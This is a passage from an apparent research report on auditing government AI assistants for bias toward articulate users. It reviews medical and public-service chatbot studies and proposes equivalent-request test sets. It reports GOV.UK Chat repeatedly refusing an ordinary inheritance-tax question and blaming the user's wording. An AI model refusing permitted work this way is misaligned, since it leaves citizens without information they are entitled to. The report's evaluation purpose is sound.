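The simulated patients were also much too uniform. Each combination of model and scenario had ten simulated patients, and in 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Scenarios where simulated patients struggled to choose the right level of care were only slightly more likely to be hard for people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. Any audit that uses a model in place of citizens may have the same problems.

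### Have newer models solved the problem?

All three models in the trial date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do any better. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with current models. Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial records, lists a randomised trial in which members of the public use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, but gives no results.

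Newer models still make mistakes when they work alone. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems. But all three sometimes underestimated the urgency and failed to mention important warning signs.

AI models also struggle to obtain facts through conversation. *Hx2Dx* (2026) reports that GPT Luna 6 diagnosed 83.9% of cases correctly when given the full details, but 56.3% when it worked from interviews conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the model that did best at diagnosing through conversation. Every other model did better with GLM's interviews than with its own, so the choice of questions made a large difference.

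Models can fail even when they have enough information. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) classifies 943 consultations that three slightly older models failed. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it had enough evidence but gave vague or generic advice.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) looked at how models respond to a short, clumsy first message. They wrote four cases and ran each once on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In 9 of the 12 runs, the first reply included home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

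One case began "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning." The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be an emergency, but none of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medication. Another patient wrote only "chest hurt", and all three models asked questions and listed warning signs before anything else. Both messages left out nearly everything, but the first suggested a harmless cause and the second sounded alarming. These four invented cases suggest that a person who plays down a problem, or guesses wrongly at its cause, may not get the questions that would correct the mistake, though they can't show how common this is.

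A larger study that Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues cite found a similar result. It tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on messages describing symptoms. In borderline cases, the advice was much more likely to change when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, and the changes were mostly towards less urgent care.

### The same illness in a different voice

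A separate group of studies keeps the clinical facts and changes how the patient describes them. The most detailed, *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026), used a language model to retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices. One was clinical, one dwelt on money and work, and one used the language of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. A second model checked that every original fact was still there, and three doctors who reviewed 300 of the retellings found nothing missing or altered.

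Twelve open-weight models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the voice about money and work, and 53.1% in the traditional voice. On average, the models gave 26% more wrong answers in the two patients' voices than in the clinical one, although the original facts were the same. Every model did worse in both patients' voices.

In one case, the clinical version read "no hallucinations", while the traditional version read "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease, a form of dementia, from the clinical version. With the traditional version, eight of 11 chose a different dementia that typically causes visual hallucinations, even though the patient had denied having any.

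The versions differed in more than voice. The patients' retellings were more than twice as long, usually contained extra medical details, and gave the patient's exact age only about half the time. Singh and colleagues tested whether these differences explained the gap in accuracy. The missing age explained a small part of it, and length and extra details explained no detectable part. In 84 of the retellings about money and work, the program had accidentally added the complete original case at the end, yet accuracy on those was still 6.8 points lower than in the clinical voice. The researchers don't attribute the gap to voice alone, because they also used a more random setting to generate the patients' versions.

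The models were small by current standards, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. The gap did not shrink as models got larger within that range, but this is weak evidence about the far larger models a government might buy. The voices are also a language model's imitations of how poorer or more traditional patients talk, and the doctors found the traditional one the least realistic.

Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke removed only 14% of the gap. The gap fell by about half when the same model first rewrote the account as a clinical summary and then answered from the summary alone. But the model sometimes invented plausible details when rewriting, and an invented detail about someone's income could lead to a wrong decision about benefits.

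Singh and colleagues had exam answers to mark against but no human readers for comparison. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared models with human readers in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They made some patients' messages sound uncertain, with phrases such as "sort of" and "maybe", and others colourful, with exclamations and words such as "really". Four models and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient could manage at home, should see someone in person, or needed tests or other resources.

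When the style changed but the clinical content did not, the models' decisions changed more than the students' did. This is more striking because no student saw two versions of the same case, so differences between individual students should have made the human decisions look less stable. Trained people are apparently less swayed by hesitation and exaggeration than these models were, though the newest model was from 2024.

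Gourabathina and colleagues measured changes in decisions, not errors, and the students often disagreed about the right decision. The finding is therefore evidence that phrasing affects decisions, but it doesn't show that uncertain patients got worse advice. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Gourabathina and others in which typing errors and colourful language changed models' recommendations about urgency.

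Two other studies are weaker evidence. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) describes three small programs that were trained to diagnose illnesses from clear descriptions, then tested on rambling ones. Their accuracy fell from 97–98% to 79–87% on the most rambling versions. These programs are far simpler than a chat assistant, and their training included no untidy text. The rambling could also be misleading. In one account of psoriasis, a skin disease, the patient mentions hives, pollen and a new cat, which all suggest an allergy.

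*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* reports that rewording medical exam questions lowered accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%. But the paper does not define accuracy among its measures or include it in its results table, so the drop is hard to interpret. Some rewordings also made the language more technical, such as changing "fever" to "pyrexia", so the experiment barely reflects how patients speak.

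### When facts are missing or wrong

The damage from missing facts is easier to establish. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) removed one category of information at a time from medical exam questions. The models' accuracy generally fell whichever category was removed. Examination findings and test results mattered most in the easier of two sets of questions, while the patient's account of the symptoms and when they began mattered most in the harder set.

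The same study suggests why confident writers might sometimes do worse. When the researchers added a false opinion from other doctors to each question, it misled the models more often if it was definite ("Other physicians ruled out...") than if it was tentative. An assistant might likewise agree with a citizen who confidently misstates a rule, but correct one who sounds unsure. Nobody has tested this with benefit rules, and the models in the study were from 2024 or early 2025.

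### From symptoms to benefit rules

Both losses in Bean and colleagues' trial could occur in a public service. Elena's shortest request leaves out her earnings, just as the participant with gallstones left out where the pain was. If an assistant responds with the conditions for two childcare schemes, she has to work out which apply to her family, much as participants had to choose between the diagnoses a chatbot suggested.

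The size of the losses may be quite different. Diagnosis can depend on almost any detail, while eligibility for a childcare scheme depends on a short list of facts, known in advance, that the service could ask for one by one. Earnings are also easier to report than pain, because they appear on a payslip. But the trial used common illnesses that many participants may have recognised, and far fewer people could guess that a childcare scheme depends on what each parent expects to earn over the next three months.

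Searching official pages can't supply a fact that the citizen has left out, though it might make an assistant's answers more reliable. Command R+ searched the internet and mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models did, but its users didn't name a larger number of relevant conditions than the other models' users did.

The trial gives only indirect evidence about articulacy. It shows that people in general get much less out of a chatbot than its test scores suggest. If everyone lost the same amount, the service would be worse than those scores suggest but would not favour anyone. Less articulate people might well lose more, since they may find it harder both to give a full account and to pick the right point out of a long reply. However, Bassignana and colleagues' survey gives reason to doubt this, because its lower-status users wrote longer requests than its higher-status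 users. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the trial with questions about benefits or tax, measuring participants' literacy and English beforehand.

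## What tests of government assistants have measured and left out

Governments and researchers have tested AI assistants on questions about tax, benefits and visas. Most of these tests measure how often the answers are right. Few also record who wrote each question and how they worded it, which is necessary to show whether the answers favour articulate people.

### Two pilots of GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots of the British assistant. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked it 2,670 questions inside the GOV.UK app over four weeks.

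Accuracy rose from 76% at the first measurement to 90% at the latest. Subject experts and automated tools mark the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance. Many of the inaccurate answers answered only part of the question.

That standard is strict, but assessors who work from logs see only what a person typed, not their circumstances. If Elena typed her shortest request and received a correct list of general conditions, an assessor could fairly mark the answer as accurate, even though she still wouldn't know whether her family qualifies.

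The web pilot also included 99 remote usability tests, in which each participant attempted five timed tasks. These come closer to the kind of test needed, because researchers who set a task can know the right outcome in advance. The Government Digital Service does not report how often participants succeeded or how success varied between them.

The pilots' one finding about wording was that some users of the web version phrased questions in ways the assistant couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. The team then let the assistant ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. The post doesn't give an earlier answer rate, so readers can't tell how much the clarifying questions helped.

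The answer rate and the accuracy rate need to be read together. If the 90% accuracy rate covers only questions that got an answer, about 79 of every 100 questions within scope get an accurate answer, 9 get a wrong or incomplete one and 12 get none. Awkward phrasing led to missing answers in the web pilot, so people who phrase their questions well could benefit mainly by getting an answer more often. A department that compared groups only on accuracy would miss this advantage.

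The post does not break down either rate by literacy, education or first language. The app pilot probably under-represented people who struggle with technology, because participants had to install a trial version through TestFlight, Apple's system for testing unfinished apps. After a quiet release in March 2026, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service reports the same level of performance as in the pilot, but again gives no breakdown. When a reader of the launch announcement asked for figures on people whom digital services leave out, the official reply gave none.

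New Zealand had a similar experience when Govt.nz, its government information site, piloted an assistant that sometimes misunderstood what people meant or gave wrong answers with too much certainty. Clarifying questions made it more accurate, though the team says understanding what users intend needs more work. The assistant also caused confusion when it tried to work out whether people were eligible for something, which agencies' existing online tools already did.

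In that pilot, 85% of participants said the assistant was more efficient than their previous way of finding government information. Govt.nz doesn't report how many people took part or whether less fluent users agreed. In Britain, 73% of app users who answered a survey found GOV.UK Chat useful. These ratings are weak evidence of quality because people may be satisfied with a wrong answer that sounds confident.

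### What outsiders found after the launch

Outsiders could try GOV.UK Chat after its official launch in May 2026. Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates, asked it whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his eligibility for Tax-Free Childcare. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the assistant told him he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit".

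In fact, the scheme excludes parents with incomes above £100,000. The conclusion may still have been right, because the rise would take his salary to exactly £100,000, but the reason given was false. A parent who relied on that reason could accept a slightly larger rise, or overlook some taxable savings interest, and lose the support.

Neidle received the false statement even though his question was clear and contained exact figures. He could spot the error because he already knew the rule. Someone who didn't know it would have to follow the assistant's link to the official page and find the relevant condition, which is harder for people with low literacy.

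He also asked whether he would have to declare and pay tax on £1,300 from selling two MacBooks on eBay. The assistant replied that this depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax, which left the user to work out whether it was. Neidle called this answer "stupid", since that tax does not apply to a MacBook.

Ian Murray, the minister responsible, said the assistant was "much more accurate than the human context", but LBC reports no figures for this. A fair comparison would include callers who explain themselves badly, because helpline staff can ask them what they mean.

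The consumer organisation Which? had one of its writers try the assistant with readers' common tax questions. She asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and it repeatedly refused to answer. On her third attempt, it told her to rephrase the question, so she asked how to reduce the value of her estate for inheritance tax purposes, and it refused again. The assistant probably had a rule against giving advice, which would have applied however she worded the question. But telling her to rephrase implied that her wording was at fault, which might have led someone less sure of their English to keep trying.

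Her question about rental income shows a different problem. The assistant explained the basic rules and reporting limits but didn't mention Making Tax Digital, a new reporting system for landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. When she asked about Making Tax Digital by name, the assistant gave a detailed answer with thresholds and dates. A landlord who had never heard of the scheme would have had no reason to ask about it.

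Which? also reports that the assistant has no translation feature, because the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. People with limited English must manage with English answers or translate them with no guarantee of accuracy. A taxpayer who follows a wrong answer still owes the tax and may have to pay a penalty.

Both testers were fluent and knew the subject, so their examples can't tell us whether other people do worse. They show that a well-worded question doesn't guarantee a good answer, and that knowing the rules helps people both ask questions and check the answers.

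### Questions that language models wrote

Trials with real users are slow and expensive, so researchers have built *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with agreed answers that they can put to many models. A benchmark's usefulness for this subject depends heavily on who wrote its questions.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions and answers about British public services. The project came from the Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London. A language model, Qwen 2.5, generated the questions and expected answers from 2,781 official pages.

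Models tend to write stiff questions full of keywords, so the researchers had Qwen imitate the style of posts on public forums, mainly Reddit. The questions average about 120 characters, or roughly 20 words, which is close to the length of requests typed by middle- and higher-status people in Bassignana and colleagues' survey. Forum posts are more natural than official prose, but people who struggle to write are probably scarce there too.

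Each question has an invented asker with an age group, an income, a region, one of five levels of education and one of three levels of digital literacy. Researchers could use these labels to compare scores between groups, but the paper reports results only by model. *OpenGovCorpus*, by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the project that included an automated grader that took the asker's characteristics into account.

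Even a comparison by digital literacy would need care, because the simulated users asked different questions and a lower score for one group could mean that its questions were harder. A language model also generated the wording, which may not match how people with that level of digital literacy write.

Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models, which had to answer without searching official pages. A small language model, Llama 3.1, split each model's answer into claims and checked them against the expected answer. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of claims that the expected answer supports with a measure of how many of the expected facts the model's answer covers.

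With no examples to guide them, the models' average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Typical answers scored higher than these averages, which a minority of very poor answers pulled down. ChatGPT 5.2, for instance, had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81. One poor answer from Llama 3.1, reported in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, was that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. This error could send a parent to court unnecessarily.

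The Open Data Institute calls for action on the "high levels of inconsistency" in current systems. The benchmark measured how much answer quality varies from one question to another. It did not compare different wordings of the same question, so it is not evidence that phrasing affects the answers.

The scores may also be unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest even though it made about 17 more claims per answer than the expected answers contained. The expected answers averaged only about 80 words, too few to support that many additional facts. Either many of the claims repeated one another, or the model that checked them was lenient.

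The scoring would also penalise an assistant for asking a clarifying question before answering. If the assistant replied to Elena's shortest request by asking what she earns, its reply would contain none of the expected facts.

### Precise questions and failed searches

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used 4,097 questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia to test ten models that could search the web. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions from 576 official pages, and two researchers independently checked each question.

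These questions are much further from everyday speech than those in CitizenQuery-UK. Each concerns a single jurisdiction and can be answered from one official page. The model is given eight options, one or more of which may be right, and gets credit only if it chooses all the right ones and no others.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78.3% of the questions correctly. On a sample of 150 questions, it scored 77.3%, while five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7%. The volunteers came from the researchers' personal networks, so their result doesn't show how well people with low literacy would do by searching for themselves, which matters to a government deciding whether an assistant improves on its website.

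The models averaged 65.6% accuracy on questions about federal services and 56.7% on questions about local ones. People who depend heavily on local services could therefore get worse answers however well they phrase their questions. An audit would have to give every group the same mix of subjects so that this gap isn't mistaken for an advantage from good phrasing.

Liu and colleagues also investigated why models answered incorrectly. They gave each model the correct official page and asked the question again. If the model then answered correctly, they checked its original search history. On average, the model had not searched at all in 34.5% of failures, and had searched without finding the right page in another 37.6%. Only 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's failures persisted once it had the page.

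Models that miss the right page when questions are this precise might miss it more often when the person asking doesn't know the official terms. CIVI can't be used to check this because it contains no vague or clumsy questions.

Its results on repeated searching are more encouraging. A single search improved average accuracy by less than one percentage point over answering from memory, but letting models search in up to three rounds, with several queries in each, improved it by 10 points. Perhaps models that can write several queries of their own recover from a poor first attempt. An assistant that searches this way might also compensate for some poorly worded requests, but someone would have to test it with such requests.

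### Direct and long-winded questions in Portugal

Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) worded the same need in two ways for the assistant on Portugal's official portal, gov.pt. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* tested whether a small system running on local computers could match that assistant. It also included several models that had no access to the portal's pages in the comparison.

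The researchers wrote 146 direct questions by hand. Most had an answer on the portal, but 21 were outside its scope, such as a request for a codfish recipe. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write longer versions with plausible background, and chose and corrected the results themselves. For example, one direct question was how to report an archaeological find. In the longer version, the person says they found some objects that looked very old while out for a stroll, and asks where to report this archaeological find.

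A language model, Llama 3.3, scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how closely it matched the correct one. The table shows average scores. Gervásio is a family of models adapted for Portuguese, and "70B" means 70 billion parameters.

| System | Direct questions | Longer questions | Change with longer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 | down 0.17 |
| gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 | down 0.01 |
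| Gervásio 70B | 3.53 | 3.55 | up 0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.29 | 3.45 | up 0.16 |
| Qwen 32B | 3.31 | 3.10 | down 0.21 |
| Mistral 24B | 3.25 | 3.24 | down 0.01 |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 | down 0.14 |
| Gervásio 8B | 2.56 | 2.48 | down 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.54 | 2.35 | down 0.19 |

The official assistant did equally well with both kinds of question. This is encouraging for people who explain their circumstances at length, as Bassignana and colleagues' lower-status participants tended to do. But Branco and colleagues report only averages, not how many individual answers changed.

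They conclude that background in a question helps models larger than 32 billion parameters and hinders smaller ones. The small models' scores broadly fit this conclusion, though Mistral's hardly changed. The evidence for large models is poor, because only Llama 3.3 improved noticeably and it was also the model used to judge the answers. The system that scored highest on direct questions used a 70-billion-parameter model, and it did worse on the longer questions.

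That system gave no useful answer to 6% of the questions within its scope because it wrongly classified them as off-topic. Branco and colleagues don't say how many of these were longer versions. Background details, such as a mention of a stroll, might well lead software to misjudge a question's subject, so an audit should count these mistaken refusals separately for each wording.

The comparison covers only a narrow range of wordings. Both versions of each question are fluent, and in the published examples the longer one still contains the official term or the name of the right agency. But a person who finds old coins in a field may not know the phrase "archaeological find", and a person with a housing question may not know which agency is responsible. The study tests whether an assistant can ignore background information, but it doesn't test whether the assistant can understand someone who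 lacks the vocabulary.

A few readers mistook the Government Digital Service's blog post about its pilots for a helpdesk, and their comments show how some citizens write. One began "I want pay for council tax bill" and went on to describe a conversation about a discount. Another asked how to get a letter about aid for their children, and staff had to ask which service they meant. None of the published examples from these benchmarks looks much like either comment.

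### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, includes consistency in its tests of chatbots. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on ten weeks in which its team asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. Staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions asked for simple facts, and others covered contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's definition of consistency includes giving materially the same answer to a question "when asked in different ways", which is close to what a test for favouring well-phrased questions needs to measure.

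Many answers were reliable, with only a handful of clear inconsistencies. The summary of findings doesn't separate changes over time from changes caused by wording. The chatbots were also general-purpose products, so the results don't apply directly to an assistant that answers only from official guidance.

Full Fact found a weakness that could favour people who know the system. Where rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several models gave one nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. Users who don't know that the rules differ may not think to say where they live, so they could get an answer for the wrong nation even if their question is well written.

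America.gov, the US government's new assistant, shows how quickly a service can change. It launched on 29 September 2026 and answers from published government sources (Cameron, *Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims*). A day later, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reported that some users were getting answers to political questions while others got refusals. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the assistant had stopped addressing certain political questions it had answered at first.

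These reports concern politics, not benefits or tax, and it is unclear whether users got different responses at the same time because of an update, their wording or chance. An auditor who sent fluent requests one day and clumsy ones the next could easily mistake such a change for a bias towards articulate users. Sending both versions several times in the same session, in random order, would reduce that risk.

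## Writing equivalent requests for an audit

None of these tests of government assistants compared skilled and clumsy requests that came from the same need and had the same known answer. To make that comparison, an auditor has to build a set of requests, which takes five steps: choosing needs from the service's records, writing a case file for each, writing skilled and clumsy versions of each request, checking that the versions are equivalent, and freezing the set before anyone tests the assistant.

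### Choosing the needs

The auditor should draw on both the assistant's logs and call-centre records. The logs show what users ask but leave out people who never tried the assistant, some of whom appear in the call-centre records. A call handler's notes may also explain what a confused caller turned out to need, which is missing from the log of a failed chat.

Wrong answers can do the most harm when the need is less common. Suppose that of 1,000 recorded requests, 700 ask where to find a form, 250 concern the size of a payment, and 50 concern a deadline that could cost someone their claim. A proportional sample of 60 would include only three about deadlines. By taking 20 of each type instead, the auditor can examine more deadline requests and still weight the results to match the original mix.

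Some serious needs hardly appear in the records, because people don't know there is anything to ask. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Denmark's 21-page guideline on extra study grants for disabled students. According to page 14, if an applicant doesn't supply requested information by the deadline, the agency decides without it, which often means rejection. Complaints and appeals are a good place to find such needs.

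### Protecting the people in the logs

GOV.UK Chat's filter for contact and card details doesn't make its logs anonymous. A rare illness and the name of a village may be enough to identify someone.

The safest approach is for a few authorised staff to read the logs inside the service. For each request, they note the need, the missing facts and the kinds of mistake, then invent a different person with the same need. They copy none of the original text into the test set. They also should not paste logs into an outside language model to anonymise them, because that discloses the contents. Before they start, the department's data-protection officer should confirm that the service's privacy notice covers this use.

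If the auditor can't access logs, questions people have posted in public are a partial substitute. *Towards Query Logs for Privacy Studies* (2020) describes how 100 paid workers turned existing written questions into search queries, as an alternative to using real people's searches. The workers could copy words from the question, so this method is better for finding out what people want to know than how they would phrase it.

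### Writing a case file

A *case file* describes one invented citizen's circumstances and gives the correct answer, which the auditor works out in advance. To write one, the auditor starts with the official rules. Chalkidis and colleagues converted parts of two Danish guidelines into explicit logical rules that a computer can follow. One guideline, for people who had been near someone with Covid-19, was essentially a decision tree. Did they live with the infected person? If not, had they had physical contact, and when was the last time? An auditor can list such questions on paper. Each one asks for a fact that the answer may depend on, so the list shows which facts the case file must contain.

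Elena, the bakery worker, wants help with nursery fees. Her eligibility depends on her daughter's age, what each parent expects to earn, whether the family claims Universal Credit, their immigration status and where they live. The correct answer is that the family qualifies for both childcare schemes. The file should also contain details that don't affect the answer, such as the bakery, because real people have to choose what to mention.

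Each rule in the file needs a link to the official page and the date the auditor read it. The Danish government frequently updated its Covid guidelines, so an answer that was correct in March could be wrong by May. A second person should then work out the answer from the same pages without seeing the first person's result.

The auditor needs a second case file to catch an assistant that assumes ordinary earnings, because that assumption is correct for Elena. The second applicant can match Elena except that she works eight hours a week and expects to earn £1,352 over three months. That is below the minimum, so she doesn't qualify for Tax-Free Childcare. An assistant that ignores earnings will get one of the two cases wrong.

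### Strict paraphrases and unassisted requests

The main choice in designing the set is whether every version must contain the same facts. A *strict paraphrase* rewords the original request but keeps every fact in it. Strict paraphrases isolate the effect of wording, because a missing fact can't explain why the assistant answers the original correctly and the paraphrase wrongly.

An *unassisted request* is what a person writes when given only the case file, even if they leave out facts. Testing with these requests comes closer to measuring the whole disadvantage faced by people who word things badly, because they may also omit the fact that decides their case, much as participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial left out symptoms.

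An audit needs both strict paraphrases and unassisted requests. If it used only strict paraphrases, an assistant could appear fair while failing everyone who doesn't know that earnings matter. The auditor couldn't tell from unassisted requests alone whether the assistant had misread clumsy English or had never received the necessary fact, and those faults need different remedies.

For a third version, the auditor takes an unassisted request and adds the missing facts in the writer's own style. If the answer becomes correct, the omission was probably the problem. If it stays wrong, the wording is a more likely cause.

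### One case file in eleven versions

The table shows versions of Elena's case for the main kinds of variation. The first eight versions and the last state the same facts about work, earnings, benefits and the child's age. None of these nine mentions immigration status or where the family lives, so the correct answer to each is that the family appears to qualify for both schemes if it meets the conditions on both points.

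| Version | Elena's request |
|---|---|
| First fluent wording | We are both employed and have a two-year-old. I work 20 hours a week at £13 an hour, my husband's salary is £30,000, and we do not receive Universal Credit. Are we eligible for government support with childcare costs? |
| Second fluent wording | Could my husband and I get government help with the cost of childcare for our two-year-old? He has a salary of £30,000, and I earn £13 an hour for 20 hours a week. We do not receive Universal Credit. |
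| Everyday words for official terms | We both work and we've got a two-year-old. I do 20 hours a week at £13 an hour, my husband makes £30,000, and we're not on Universal Credit. Can we get help with nursery fees? |
| Spelling mistakes | We are both employd and have a two-year-old. I work 20 hours a week at £13 an hour, my husbands salery is £30,000, and we do not recieve Universal Credit. Are we elegible for goverment support with childcare costs? |
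| Missing function words | We both employed and have two-year-old. I work 20 hours week at £13 hour, my husband salary £30,000, and we not receive Universal Credit. We eligible for government support with childcare costs? |
| Need buried in a story | My mum used to look after our two-year-old but she's moved to Spain, so we're looking at a nursery near the bakery where I work. It's got a lovely garden. I do 20 hours a week at £13 an hour, my husband's on £30,000 and we're not on Universal Credit. Would the government pay for any of it? |
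| Several questions in one | We are both employed and have a two-year-old. I work 20 hours a week at £13 an hour, my husband's salary is £30,000, and we do not receive Universal Credit. How do I get a copy of her birth certificate, and are we eligible for government support with childcare costs? |
| Speech-to-text errors | we are both employed and have a to year old i work 20 hours a week at £13 an hour my husband salary is £30000 and we do not receive universal credit are we eligible for government support with child care costs |
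| Missing facts, fluent | We both work and have a two-year-old. Is there any help available with nursery fees? |
| Missing facts, limited English | daughter 2 year. me and husband work. goverment pay nursery? |
| Limited English with the facts restored | daughter 2 year. me and husband work. i work 20 hour, 13 pound hour. husband 30000 year. no universal credit. goverment pay nursery? |

For the two requests with missing facts, the case file should include a description of a good reply. Here, the assistant would either ask about earnings and Universal Credit or explain that the answer depends on them. For the request with several questions, the auditor compares only the answer about childcare with the answers to the other versions.

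Rewording a request can easily change a fact by accident. In the version with everyday words, "we don't get any benefits" would sound more natural than "we're not on Universal Credit", but it is a broader claim and would be false if the family received Child Benefit. In the speech-to-text version, software could easily transcribe "thirteen" as "thirty". That error is realistic and worth testing, but a request containing it is no longer a strict paraphrase.

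Most of these versions contain one difficulty at a time, which helps to show what causes a failure. Real people have several at once, and testing each difficulty alone does not reliably predict their combined effect. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* that learners' English and typing errors together generally lowered performance more than either alone, but the combined loss was not simply the sum of the two. The last version of Elena's request therefore combines several difficulties.

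### Why the set needs a second fluent wording

Any rewording of a request can change some answers, even when the new version is just as fluent, as happened in Schmidtová and colleagues' translation experiment. If an audit uses only one fluent wording of each request, auditors can't tell whether a different answer to the clumsy version comes from its clumsiness or from the rewording alone.

The second fluent wording is a control that shows how often rewording alone changes the result. Suppose the auditor tests 200 cases, and the version with spelling mistakes changes the result in 24 of them, while the second fluent wording changes it in 18. The spelling mistakes may then matter less than the 24 changes suggest. The auditor should also check the direction of the changes, since the 18 may be gains and losses in equal numbers while most of the 24 are losses.

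Someone who hasn't seen the first fluent wording should write the second one from the case file. If the second were only a light edit of the first, it would probably change fewer answers than a full rewording, and the clumsy versions would then look worse by comparison than they are.

### Who should write the requests

Real requests from the logs are the most authentic source, and they are already written. But nobody knows the full circumstances of the people who wrote them, so there is often no known correct answer to mark the assistant's replies against. They are more useful for showing which mistakes people make, and how often.

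The best source of unassisted requests is people who write from a case file. Researchers who study search engines have worked this way for years. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 10,835 searches for 100 needs, written by 263 people who saw only a short story about someone's need. A newer collection, described in *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026), has ten people's wordings for each of 50 needs. One writer per need would be too few, because studies reviewed in *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) found more than fifty different wordings of a single need.

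Paying people to write requests is fairly cheap. In *Towards Query Logs for Privacy Studies*, workers took 116 seconds on average to turn a question into a search. Reusens and colleagues paid their writers at least €12.11 an hour, which comes to about 40 cents per search. A full request would take longer, especially for someone who finds writing hard. Recruiting such people, for example through adult-education classes or advice centres, is likely to cost more than paying them.

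The weakness of this method is that people borrow words from what they have just read. The auditor could give them a mock payslip and a nursery bill, or a recording in their first language, instead of a written summary. People with low literacy could listen to the case and dictate their request. Reusens and colleagues required secondary-level English and discarded requests from people who misunderstood the task. The auditor shouldn't do either, because that would remove the people of most concern.

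Rule-based software can produce strict paraphrases with little effort once someone has written the rules. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues inserted mistakes in articles, prepositions, verbs and spelling, in the proportions found in real learners' writing. They controlled the number and position of the mistakes and kept certain words unchanged. In an audit, those words should include every amount, date and "not". Learners typically make errors in 10% to 20% of words, and the misspelled version of Elena's request is within that range, with six errors in 39 words.

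But those four types account for only 37% to 43% of the corrections in the collections of learners' writing that Marcuzzi and colleagues used. Their rules change one word at a time, so they don't reproduce the order in which a struggling writer presents things, or the everyday phrase that person uses in place of an official term. They also can't imitate a writer who leaves out a fact without knowing that it matters.

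Language models can rewrite requests more freely and in huge numbers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model produced five rewordings for each of nearly 54,000 questions. It refused only 31, typically because of explicit language or content that triggered its safety rules. For a public service, a model might refuse to reword questions about abuse or self-harm, so the auditor should check that refusals haven't removed any serious need from the set.

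Models can also imitate people learning English. *Trans-EnV* (2025), by Lee, Kim and colleagues, describes a system that applies one feature of learners' English at a time, while a second model checks after each change that the meaning is the same. Liu, Yang and colleagues used it to rewrite exam questions in the English of beginners with eight different first languages. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 85.7% to between 68.8% and 73.7%, depending on the first language. In Reusens and colleagues' study, where real people wrote the requests, the penalty for non-native speakers was very small, if there was one.

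The two results are not directly comparable, because the real writers had much better English and the tasks were different. Still, the system replaces difficult words with simpler ones, and the meaning of an exam question may depend on the difficult word. Some of the fall could therefore come from questions whose meaning had changed slightly. An auditor who relied on this method alone could report a much larger penalty than real citizens face.

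When models write unassisted requests, the main fault is that the requests include knowledge the person asking would probably lack. Ma and colleagues asked eight models to write searches based on the same short stories that people had seen. In one story, a friend was worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model's search included "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms the friend would probably learn only from the results.

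About a third of the models' searches (33.5%) contained at least one such term. Even when instructed to avoid these terms, the models used them in 20.7% of searches. The automatic test behind these figures flags too many terms, since people who checked a sample agreed with at most 68% of its verdicts. Removing the flagged terms worsened the search results more than removing other words did. Requests containing such terms could therefore help an assistant find the right page, which would hide the disadvantage that the audit is supposed to measure.

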